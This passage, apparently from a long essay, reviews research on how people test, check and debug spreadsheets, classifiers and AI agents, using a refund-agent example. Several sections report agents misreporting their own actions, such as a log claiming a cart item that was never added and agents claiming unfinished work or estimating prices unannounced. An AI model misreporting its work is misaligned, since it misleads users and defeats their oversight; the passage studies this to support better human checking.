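Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, and their responses are some of the best evidence that a wrong mental model hinders debugging. Operator often froze without an error message. Some people didn't realize that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings, or themselves. Many thought Operator had misunderstood them and kept rewording their prompts until the interviewer stepped in. If they had understood the agent better, they would have known that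 rewording was pointless, although they still might not have been able to get Operator past a website that was blocking it.

These people were newcomers, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into another product, so these errors may be gone. Practice would presumably clear up some confusion, such as what the sign-in request meant. But the AuPair listeners grew more confident with use and no more accurate, so experience alone may not clear up all of it.

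### Whether a better model makes a better debugger

One correct belief about an agent can prevent a serious mistake. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of .gitignore, a file that lists what version-control software should leave out of a project's shared history. A user who believes that a coding agent can't read the listed files may accidentally send sensitive data to an outside company. Knowing a lot about neural networks probably wouldn't prevent this, but knowing that the agent can read those files would.

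This may partly explain why overall scores predicted so little in the radio study. A listener who only rates songs gains nothing from knowing where the descriptive words come from. The shop owner needs to know specifically that her agent may settle an ambiguous instruction by itself and carry on without mentioning it. The evidence so far better fits the narrower claim that knowledge helps when it bears on a choice the user faces than the claim that more understanding generally means better control.

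Even specific knowledge is harder to get when an agent varies from run to run. Suppose the refund agent counts from the order date in one run out of five. A single trial of the disputed return would then come out right 80% of the time, and five trials would all come out right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Knowing that the agent *usually* counts from delivery wouldn't tell her what it will do with the next coat, but it would still help her debug by giving her a reason to write the start date into the instruction.

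Updates are a bigger problem for any approach that relies on teaching users. Shome and colleagues cite research showing that an update can upset people's mental models and make users less successful, even when it improves the AI model, and they point to users' reactions to the release of GPT-5. The AuPair listeners who received instruction kept their accurate mental models for five days, which was useful because the radio still worked the same way. If it had changed on the third day, those models could have misled them. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier six-week study of a system that predicted whether managers could be interrupted. Explanations cleared up some of the participants' misconceptions, but the overall structure of their mental models stayed the same.

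The shop owner could also ask the agent how it counts the 30 days, as she would ask an employee. This is the easiest way to learn about the agent, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats language models' reports about themselves as weak evidence. The agent might answer "from delivery", because that is the sensible reading of her question, and then the next morning count from the order date. She would learn more by testing it more than once on a made-up order with a slow delivery.

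## How well users judge and test what they have built

Testing the agent with a made-up order helps the shop owner only if she can tell when its answer is wrong. The oldest evidence on this ability comes from spreadsheets. Someone who builds a spreadsheet sees the results at once and must decide whether to believe them, often with nothing to compare them against.

### Errors and overconfidence

*Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) summarizes figures on spreadsheet errors that Raymond Panko published in 1998. In audits of workplace spreadsheets, 20% to 40% contained errors, and the share reached 90% for some financial models. When people built spreadsheets for a study, over 60% of the spreadsheets contained errors, even though some of the builders were experienced.

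These figures count spreadsheets with at least one error, so they don't show that the builders were careless. If a spreadsheet has 100 formulas and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so even careful builders need to check their work.

Ko and colleagues cite many studies in which people were confident in the spreadsheets they had built despite high error rates. Professional programmers are overconfident too, though less so as they gain experience. Excel may add to the problem because it tends to produce output even when a formula is wrong. When people see values immediately but get no feedback on whether those values are correct, their overconfidence rises significantly. The agent's evening summary could make the shop owner overconfident in the same way, since it lists finished refunds without showing which ones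 deserve a second look.

### Wrong values that pass as right

Overconfidence matters more because people don't always recognize a wrong value when they look at it. In the studies that Ko and colleagues cite, 5% to 23% of end users' judgments about values were wrong. In every study, users were much more likely to accept an incorrect value than to reject a correct one.

A person could have an error rate in that range without detecting a single wrong value. Suppose a spreadsheet shows 100 values and ten are wrong. Someone who marks all 100 as correct without looking has an error rate of only 10%. The overall rate is therefore less informative than whether people accept wrong values or reject correct ones.

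Wrongly accepting a value also tends to do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A teacher who rejects a correct grade will reread the formula and lose a few minutes, but if she accepts a wrong grade, she has no reason to recheck it. The mistake does further harm when software treats her approval as evidence that the formula works. Phalgune's *Garbage in, garbage out* studied such oracle mistakes empirically.

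Ko and colleagues conclude that a tool should give more weight to rejections than to approvals, so that many approvals can't outweigh a few rejections. In a 2005 experiment they cite, Phalgune and colleagues found that a rule of this kind significantly improved a tool's feedback. By the same reasoning, if the shop owner says that one refusal looks wrong, her agent's developer should give her objection more weight than a month of decisions she let through.

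### What You See Is What You Test

Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and their colleagues designed "What You See Is What You Test", a testing method for people who would never write a test plan. They built it into Forms/3, a research spreadsheet program. Cook and colleagues illustrate it with a teacher's gradebook that averages quiz scores and adds points for extra credit.

A cell with an untested formula has a red border. The teacher looks at one student's quiz average, decides that it is right, and checks a box in the corner of the cell. The border turns blue. She hasn't had to learn anything about testing, because she only recorded a judgment about a number.

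The program tracks the data links between cells. Each link runs from where a cell gets its value to where another formula uses that value (programmers call this a *definition-use association*). When the teacher checks off a value, the program counts the links that helped produce it as covered. A blue border means her checkmarks have covered all of a cell's links, purple means some, and red means none. An indicator at the top shows the percentage of links covered in the whole spreadsheet, and she can display the links as arrows in the same colors.

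One checkmark often isn't enough to test a whole formula. Suppose the extra-credit cell awards five points for a score above 40, two points for a score from 21 to 40, and nothing for a lower score. If the teacher checks off a correct award of five points, she has tested one of the three routes through the formula, and the border turns purple. She still needs to check a student in each of the other two ranges, but she may not realize this. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) describes thinking up such cases as a significant obstacle for users.

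A button labeled "Help Me Test" searches for input values that would exercise an untested link, puts them into the gradebook, and highlights the changed cells and the results she can now judge. She still decides whether those results are right. According to Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a list of the group's own studies, people tested with their own values until that became difficult, then used the button often.

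Cook and colleagues summarize two controlled experiments that compared people with and without the method. Those who had it covered more links with fewer redundant tests and made more correct changes when modifying a spreadsheet. These differences were statistically significant, but the summary doesn't give their size. Users of the group's tools also had a more appropriate level of confidence about whether their spreadsheets contained errors. In nearly all of the group's studies, the participants were second- or third-year college business students.

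The higher coverage is weak evidence by itself, because the colored borders encourage people to raise it, and a border turns blue even if the teacher checks off a wrong value. The correct modifications are more convincing because they concern the spreadsheet itself.

Coverage also can't show that a formula leaves something out. With the shop owner's faulty refund formula, one correct refund and one correct refusal could turn the border blue, because the program counts only the links in the formula. "Help Me Test" wouldn't specifically test a slow delivery, since the formula never uses the delivery date. The arrows might help her, though, because one would come from the order date and none from the delivery date.

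### Saying what a sensible value looks like

Users of Forms/3 can also state in advance which values a cell may have. Such a statement, called an *assertion*, is usually a range, such as 0 to 100 for a quiz score. The program works out what the ranges imply for other cells. Suppose the teacher has three quizzes, each scored from 0 to 100, and forgets to divide their sum by three. The program calculates a range of 0 to 300 for her "average". If she has entered a range of 0 to 100 for that cell, the two ranges conflict and the program circles them in red. This can expose the faulty formula even when the number on the screen looks plausible, as it would for a weak student whose three scores add up to 75.

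Burnett, Cook and Pendse tested assertions in an experiment with 59 end users. All of them could use "What You See Is What You Test" while they debugged spreadsheets, but only one group also had assertions. Cook and colleagues report that this group found significantly more bugs and found them faster. Oregon State University notes that the researchers had supplied the assertions. The experiment therefore shows that people can use good assertions, but not whether they would write them.

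Some evidence suggests that they would. In *Impact of Interruption Style on End-User Debugging*, Robertson, Prabhakararao and colleagues had 38 business students debug a gradebook and a payroll spreadsheet, and 95% of the assertions the students entered were correct. But the students could probably take many of the ranges from the written description they had of what each spreadsheet was supposed to do, and the shop owner has no such description of her refund rule.

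### Hints and interruptions

That experiment mainly tested how a program should draw attention to a possible error. The tutorial never mentioned assertions. When a student pressed "Help Me Test", the program also guessed a range for some cells. These guesses were usually wrong and were meant to make the student curious enough to correct them. Sixteen students got only unobtrusive hints, such as a guessed range or a red circle, and could read an explanation by pointing at a hint. The other 22 got the same hints plus pop-up windows with the same explanations, which they had to close before continuing.

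The students who got only hints later answered 67% of questions about assertions correctly, compared with 46% for those who also got pop-ups. The gap was mostly in understanding how ranges carry over from one cell to another, which people need to know to find a faulty formula. The hints-only group also corrected more errors and had a better idea of how well they had done. The pop-up group had seen more explanations, since each student got an average of 46 pop-ups and opened about as many optional explanations as students in the other group. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people learn more from explanations they have looked for themselves.

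The 16 students in the hint group came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, although the groups had similar backgrounds. Designers should also be careful about generalizing the result, because a person can safely ignore a red circle in a gradebook for ten minutes, but a hint beside a refund is of little use once the agent has sent the money.

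### Testing at work

These tools had little effect on how people test spreadsheets. For *Spreadsheet Testing in Practice*, Roy, Hermans and Van Deursen (2017) interviewed 12 people in nine countries who used spreadsheets at work. Ten did some kind of testing, though most didn't call it that. Six checked formulas by hand without a fixed strategy, and one of them used a calculator. Another said, "I have no idea how you can test a spreadsheet!" None had used a testing tool or knew that any existed. In a survey of 72 users, a large share also tested their spreadsheets, mostly by hand. Many of the interviewees may have been unusually careful, because the researchers recruited most of them through open invitations, including in online courses on spreadsheets.

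Still, some interviewees had come up with good testing methods on their own. Six calculated the same result in two ways and compared the answers. Seven wrote extra formulas, similar to assertions, to check the main ones, for example by testing that total credits and debits add up to zero. This is some evidence for the support view, because it suggests that many users will test if the method fits their work. But people can't use a tool they have never heard of, so the method would have to be part of the software they already use.

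### Choosing the few cases worth checking

A *classifier* is a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort items into categories, as some mail filters do. Such a filter has no formulas for its user to read, and it may have to sort thousands of messages. Groce and colleagues compared ways of choosing the few cases that are worth the user's attention.

Three methods have been proposed for selecting items. The first selects items about which the classifier is least confident, the second selects items that least resemble the examples the classifier learned from, and the third selects items that lack the 20 words most useful for telling the categories apart.

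The researchers first tried the methods without human participants, on news stories, posts from online discussion groups, and an Enron employee's emails. The correct category of each item was already known, so a computer could count the mistakes in each selection of 5 to 25 items. All three methods found significantly more mistakes than random selection did, and choosing by low confidence did best in five of six comparisons. One classifier mislabeled only 3.5% of all the news stories but 63% of those chosen by low confidence. A random set of ten stories would contain at least one mistake only about 30% of the time (1 − 0.965¹⁰ ≈ 0.30).

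The researchers also simulated strategies people might use on their own, such as testing a typical example of each category. These strategies usually worked no better than random selection and sometimes worked significantly worse, because even a poor classifier tends to get typical items right. The shop owner makes the same mistake if she judges her agent by eight ordinary returns.

However, choosing items by low confidence has a serious weakness, because it puts wrong answers that the classifier is sure of near the bottom of the list. Groce and colleagues call these "surprise failures". In three of the six comparisons, choosing the items least like the training examples found more surprise failures than random selection did, at every level of confidence that counted as a surprise. The researchers thought this second method might be the best choice overall, even though it found somewhat fewer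 mistakes in total.

They then tested the methods with 48 people, mostly students, none of whom majored in computer science. Each person tried four versions of a program that sorted posts about cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. With each version, they had ten minutes to look for mistakes among 200 posts, 30 of which the program had mislabeled. Three versions marked the posts most worth checking, and one offered no suggestions.

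| How the program chose posts to suggest | Average mistakes found (out of 30) | Average helpfulness rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Least like the training examples | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Fewest useful words | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| No suggestions | 6.5 | 2.9 |

The best method nearly doubled the number of mistakes people found, a large gain for so little training. But people using it still missed about 60% of the mistakes in the time they had, even though they knew their job was to look for them.

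One of the hardest mistakes to find involved a short post asking about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. It belonged under religion, but the classifier confidently put it under computers. When the program suggested posts with few useful words, 19 of 23 people found the mistake, compared with 9 of 24 when it suggested posts the classifier had low confidence about. This is a single example, but it suggests a tool should combine several methods of choosing posts.

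To save people work, the program also copied their judgments to similar posts in the same category. In ten minutes, a person's judgments, about 55 of them, covered an average of 117 posts. The copied checkmarks were right 92% of the time, the same rate as people's own, and Groce and colleagues conclude that people could safely skip those posts. That seems a little generous, because the program copied about 55 checkmarks per session, and at an 8% error rate, four or five of those would be on wrongly sorted posts that the user would then skip.

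This study is consistent with the advice to trust rejections more than approvals, even though people agreed with the official answer 94% of the time when they were sure a label was right and only 77% of the time when they were sure it was wrong. The program had labeled 85% of the posts correctly, so an approval was likely to be right even if the person hadn't read the post carefully. Since only 15% of the labels were wrong, a rejection that is right 77% of the time is much more informative. Some of the disagreement may not have been error, because the official answer was just the discussion group where the message was posted, and people can reasonably disagree about where a message belongs.

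### Testing an agent in the same way

The shop owner could use much of this. Software could go through last year's returns, pick eight unusual ones, and show her what the agent would decide about each. If it compared delivery times, it would probably pick the coat that took 11 days to arrive, and she would have a good chance of seeing that the refusal was wrong. Choosing returns by the agent's confidence might not work, because the agent could count from the order date without showing doubt. The software could also put a small mark beside any unusual refusal in the evening summary, which she already reads.

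She could also borrow the habit of calculating a result two ways. For the coat, a spreadsheet formula that counts 30 days from delivery would give a different answer from the agent's, whatever had caused the agent's mistake. Just choosing a start date for the formula could show her what the instruction had left out. This works for refunds because the rule is simple, but it would be much harder to write a formula for whether a holiday plan is good.

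Test coverage is harder to measure for an agent than for a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet has a definite number of links, so a program can calculate what share of them the user has tested, but an agent has no fixed set of links to count. Similarity between cases could be used instead, as it was for the classifier, but only if the agent treats similar cases alike. An agent can vary from run to run, so two almost identical returns may get different decisions. A checkmark is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a formula.

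Testing an agent can also have effects outside the test. "Help Me Test" can fill a gradebook with invented scores and change nothing but some numbers. If the shop owner tests her agent with an invented return, it may send an email or try to pay a refund. She would need a way to see what the agent would do without it acting, and someone would have to build that into the product.

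## Whether users notice errors in an agent's work

Even if the shop owner tests her agent carefully, she will still have to judge the real work it has finished, usually between other jobs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people in roughly this position, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, a research agent that works in a web browser and shows a detailed trace.

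### Three studies of people checking an agent

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once, so they had to divide their attention. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and calculate how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

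One of the nine completed pizza orders was wrong, along with five of the ten recipe lists and ten of the twelve aquarium answers. In the most common aquarium error, which happened six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got to the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents have their own prices. Only two participants found out, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

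The person and the agent together produced the ten wrong answers out of twelve, so that count doesn't show that people overlooked ten obvious errors. The researchers did count how many people noticed the estimated price, and found that half did.

The participant whose pizza order was wrong had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Reading the log more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error; the participant needed to look in the cart. Users commonly complain about such false reports. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent hadn't behaved as its user expected. In about a tenth of the 6,623 cases they found, the agent had misreported its own actions, for example by claiming work it hadn't done.

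For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The *Citation* was a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. The *Specification* was a checklist of what had to be true for the answer to be right, followed by a list of the agent's assumptions. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used these summaries to judge finished answers.

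| Summary design | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The seemingly large gap between the designs may rest on only a few judgments, since the first column is consistent with 9, 12 and 15 successes out of 23. Each design also had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the Specification's tasks may have been easier.

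With every design, people were better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones, as spreadsheet users were. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger group of 86 Python programmers, who judged AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. They correctly judged 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

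In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the Specification into the full trace, so users could click a requirement to go to the relevant step. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 seconds with the original. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original.

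Participants made 48 judgments with each display, so that gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments. The reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. They improved only on right answers, rejecting two with the old display and none with the new one.

When people missed an error, they were more confident in their judgment with the new display than with the old one, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64. This comparison rests on only 11 judgments per display and the difference is barely statistically significant, so it needs repeating with more people. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements raised people's confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a step as done, the checklist also showed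 it as done.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants in the second study explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

Reading through an agent's list of steps can help users find errors. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. But it is much easier to tell from a list that a step is missing than that the agent carried one out badly. For example, "Find the youth price" is a sensible step even if the agent then makes up the price.

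Steps that look reasonable are weak evidence that an answer is right if most wrong answers have them too. Suppose one in five of an agent's answers is wrong, and the steps look reasonable for every right answer and for nine out of ten wrong ones. An answer with reasonable-looking steps still has about an 18% chance of being wrong (0.18 ÷ 0.98), only slightly less than the 20% chance before the user looked at the steps.

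Supporting evidence can mislead in the same way. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because it came with supporting screenshots, and several didn't open all of them. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Even someone who reads the screenshots carefully sees only the pages the agent visited. For most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible.

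People also tended to check what was easy to check. In the third study, most participants checked the agent's arithmetic, and some compared the text with the screenshots, but they missed errors elsewhere. Neither check would catch the refusal in the raincoat shop.

Users can miss an agent's errors even when they watch it work. Participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) watched closely, but many lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error or was waiting for them. Most relied mainly on the agent's own stated reasoning. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested web pages designed to manipulate shoppers, some people looked only at the product the agent had selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. Supervision still helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, mostly because they stopped the agent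 when it did something unexpected. This works only for errors that look unexpected.

### Goals that change during the task

What a user wants can change while the agent works. In the first Magentic-UI study, people added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, or changed the format of a list they had asked for. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste named a brand only when they saw the agent going against their preference.

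Missed errors are hard to count because users may notice a problem and accept it. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided five was "probably good enough". A researcher comparing the list with an answer key would record an error, but the user had seen the gap and didn't mind. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people completed 40 trials with an agent and failed to identify an existing error in five of them. Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as wrong, since the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections. Some participants also saw the agent carry on after a mistake and assumed it would correct itself later.

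Those eight people did much better than the participants in the aquarium task. In every trial they compared the final screenshot with what they expected, and in 35 of the 40 they then looked for the step that had gone wrong. A wrong result visible at the end is probably much easier to notice than a wrong price inside a calculation.

The agent also makes decisions that the user hasn't thought about. Magentic-UI consistently assumed that a family visiting the Seattle Children's Museum lived in Washington State, and that a family visiting the aquarium did not. The assumptions differed because the museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website makes residents tick a box.

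For this reason, the list of assumptions may be the most useful part of the Specification design. If the shop owner's evening summary contained the line "Assumed that the 30 days start on the order date", she would probably see the fault at once. The third study doesn't show that such lists help people catch more errors. But its participants were judging somebody else's request, so they couldn't know whether an assumption about that person's family was wrong. Half of them said assumptions would be more useful in everyday life.

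### Silent defects in an agent's code

Code suits these studies because researchers can decide beforehand what counts as correct. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks despite a silent defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

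Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they did not resolve (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, users did some checking of their own, but they usually checked the wrong thing. One task was to add up customers' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a canceled charge would necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

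In 23 cases, the extra checking was only general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, participants investigated a specific risk connected with the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that could expose the defect. Of those 35, five left the participant unaware of what the evidence on the screen meant, and in four, participants recognized the defect but couldn't fix it. The other 26 ended in a correct repair. Two more defects were discovered without a targeted test.

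Some defects were much harder to resolve than others. Nine of 12 people resolved the refund defect, but only one resolved the defect in a program that combined overlapping class times, which wrongly merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Most people know what a refund should do to a bill, which may be why they thought of testing one. The timetable error, like the shop owner's, appears only in cases near a boundary.

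The success rate rose with programming skill. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages are rough, but the trend was statistically significant. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident.

Experience with agents didn't help in the same way. People who often handed multistep tasks to AI were no more thorough and resolved no more defects than people who seldom did. This may be because using an agent gives people practice in making requests but teaches them little about the errors they miss, unless someone points them out. However, a study of 36 people could miss a small benefit.

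Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught a silent defect than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Most of those who caught one defect and missed the other said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. An agent might therefore get more useful information by asking its user "Did you check this as carefully as usual?" than "Are you sure?" Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the defects they resolved as on those they didn't, although some of that time presumably went on the repair.

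### What a visible failure does

In interviews before the experiment, people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked an agent's work less after it had done well for a while. A failure could reverse this. One person said that discovering a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

The experiment offers some evidence that the effect wears off quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the code visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and about 40% of those that came after one, so this comparison shows no benefit.

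Feedback on silent errors may help more. After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had actually worked. They resolved 51% of the silent defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks they did were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants' confidence in their solutions hardly changed.

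One participant thought the first three tasks had all gone well, but had failed one of them. They said that seeing this score made them check more thoroughly. People who use agents in daily life seldom get a score like this. The shop owner would learn of the error only if the refused customer complained or someone went back through her old returns.

Mittal and colleagues showed written examples of failures to 73 experienced users of agents, 45% of whom worked in software engineering, and asked how easy the failures were to notice. Participants rated the types of failure they considered most serious as the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it could happen. Experience may have taught them what to look for, but people who are good at noticing a failure are also more likely to know that they have had it. The survey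 can't separate these explanations because participants didn't have to find actual errors.

The survey also suggests that users have a poor idea of how often their agents fail. The researchers first asked all 73 participants to describe a time when an agent hadn't met their expectations, and only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read an example of it said they had experienced it.

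### Reviewing an agent by a fixed procedure

Since so much checking is badly aimed, a procedure that directs it might help. The US Army developed the *after-action review*, in which a facilitator leads a team through what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested a version for assessing AI systems, called After-Action Review for AI. It has seven steps, which would look like this in the raincoat shop:

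1. The facilitator defines the domain, which here is returns and refunds.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective, which is to refund returns made within 30 days of delivery.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen. The coat came back 24 days after delivery, so the customer should get a refund.
4. The assessor, here the shop owner, identifies what happened. The agent declined the refund.
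5. She describes why. The agent counted from the order date.
6. She writes down what she has learned from this decision.
7. After going through all the chosen decisions, she writes down what they show about the agent as a whole.

Khanna and colleagues tried the procedure with 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched an AI player lose a game based on *StarCraft II* and looked for problems in its reasoning at two points. They all saw the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the AI had considered and what it predicted each would lead to. The diagram contained ten known bugs. In one, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two new soldiers of a certain type, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them, and such a building makes one per round.

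A coin toss decided who used the review procedure. Participants who used it scored an average of 23% for finding and describing the ten bugs, compared with 8% for the others. That is about three times as high, a large difference for people with no training in AI. A larger share of their reports also described real bugs (18%, compared with 12%). Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

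It isn't clear which part of the procedure helped. Both groups predicted the AI's next move and then said what it had done. Only the review group also had to say why the AI had done it and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the diagram before moving to another, and they could label each problem. They also spent more time and sent in about twice as many reports. Persistence may explain much of the improvement, although reporting more wouldn't normally make people more accurate.

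Even with the procedure, participants earned less than a quarter of the available credit. They had to find errors inside the AI's reasoning, which is harder than noticing a wrong refund. But the task was easier in other ways, because the researchers had told them that the AI would lose and had exaggerated some bugs that earlier testers rarely found.

A lighter form of structured review has produced less convincing results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, recruited 214 people from various occupations through Prolific. Participants judged an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the AI's steps, and a second had to consider what would happen if an important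 step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to continue.

The people who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but their rate was significantly lower only than that of the "what if" group, not that of people who just clicked the button. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was linked to less accurate feedback than no prompt. It therefore seems premature for Ghosh and colleagues to recommend the assumptions prompt. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so users' preferences may not be a good guide to which prompt works.

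### Whether the procedure would survive daily use

Participants in the game study attended sessions of about two hours, including a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. A researcher watched their actions on a dashboard and spoke to anyone who seemed inattentive. Participants had to spend at least ten minutes on each of the two points in the game. If the shop owner spent ten minutes on each of nine returns, she would need an hour and a half every evening and might as well handle the returns herself.

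Software could do some of the facilitator's work. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a web tool that plays back a mission from the person's and the AI's points of view side by side, with a timeline and a chat window for questions. Someone still has to open the tool, even when nothing seems wrong.

People's accounts suggest that they often wouldn't check an agent's work thoroughly. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake, or when the AI had been reliable. In the last Magentic-UI study, several participants checked the agent's work by repeating the task themselves in the browser, but some wanted an easier way because they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

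The full procedure could make sense where errors have serious consequences and reviewing is somebody's job. Khanna and colleagues give the example of a test pilot deciding when a human should override an airplane's AI. For the shop owner, a shorter version seems more realistic. Once a week, software could pick one unusual return and ask her what should happen to it before showing her what the agent did, so that she judges the case by her own rule before reading the agent's reason. This version uses only the third and fourth steps. Both groups in the game study made predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether these steps would be enough on their own.

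### How the samples bias the answer

The participants in the most detailed studies were technology employees and Python users. The coding results are therefore almost certainly too favorable, since someone who can't read Python would probably do worse than the beginners in the study. The bias is harder to judge for the aquarium ticket task. Seeing that a price is an estimate doesn't require programming skill, and familiarity with agents made no difference in the coding study. But people who work in technology may find a long trace less daunting than most people would.

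Participants in such studies also have more reason to be suspicious than people using an agent at home. In the last Magentic-UI study, half the answers were wrong, and the participants' only job was to judge them. Two-thirds of the coding tasks began with defective code. Agents have improved since these studies, so users today may see dozens of good results before a bad one. They will have fewer errors to catch, but if even a single success makes people less attentive, they may be less likely to catch each one.

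Other features of the studies could make ordinary users look worse at noticing errors than they are. One person in the coding study said the tasks felt low stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had mattered. The shop owner has her own money at stake, and she has knowledge of her trade that a participant judging somebody else's request lacks.

The laboratory figures probably overstate how often ordinary users notice an error that nobody has told them to look for. The main exception is probably an error that someone who knows the trade can see from the result itself. If the agent refunded ten times the price of a coat, the shop owner would probably see it at once. But she couldn't tell from the evening summary whether the agent was wrong to decline a return as "too late", because the summary leaves out the delivery date.

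## Tracing a failure to its cause

If the shop owner notices that the agent wrongly refused a refund, she still has to find out why. On the support view, a good tool would let her do this herself, while on the division-of-labor view a machine would do most of the searching. Researchers have tried both approaches, first with spreadsheets and more recently with agents.

### Shading the suspects

Forms/3, the research spreadsheet in which people check off correct values, also lets them mark wrong ones. A teacher who sees that an exam average is too high can put an X in the corner of that cell. The program then shades every formula cell that contributed to the average, using darker shades for cells more likely to contain the fault. It doesn't shade cells that hold only typed-in values, so the shading won't help her find a mistyped score.

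Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, compare three ways of choosing the shades, called Test Count, Blocking and Nearest Consumers. *Test Count* keeps a tally for each cell of the wrong and right values it has helped produce, and two right values offset one wrong value. Ruthruff, Prabhakararao and colleagues (2004), in *Interactive, Visual Fault Localization Support for End-User Programmers*, express this weighting as a formula for a version of Blocking. Applied to Test Count, it is

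*suspicion* = max(1, 2 × *failed* − *passed*)

where *failed* is the number of X-marks on values the cell contributed to, and *passed* is the number of checkmarks on such values. Once a cell has contributed to a value with an X-mark, its score can't fall below 1. Checkmarks can make it paler but can't remove it from the search.

In an invented gradebook, a student scored 60 out of 80 on the midterm and 140 out of 200 on the final exam. Those scores are 75% and 70%, so the exam average should be 72.5%. But the midterm formula divides by 75 instead of 80, which gives 80% and raises the average to 75%.

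The teacher puts an X on the average. The average and the two formula cells that feed into it now score 2 each. She works out that 140 out of 200 is 70% and checks off the final percentage, whose score drops to 1. The other two cells stay at 2. She reads the formula for the average, finds nothing wrong with it, and turns to the midterm formula, where she sees the 75.

But suppose she had also glanced at the midterm percentage, thought that 80% looked about right for this student, and checked it off.

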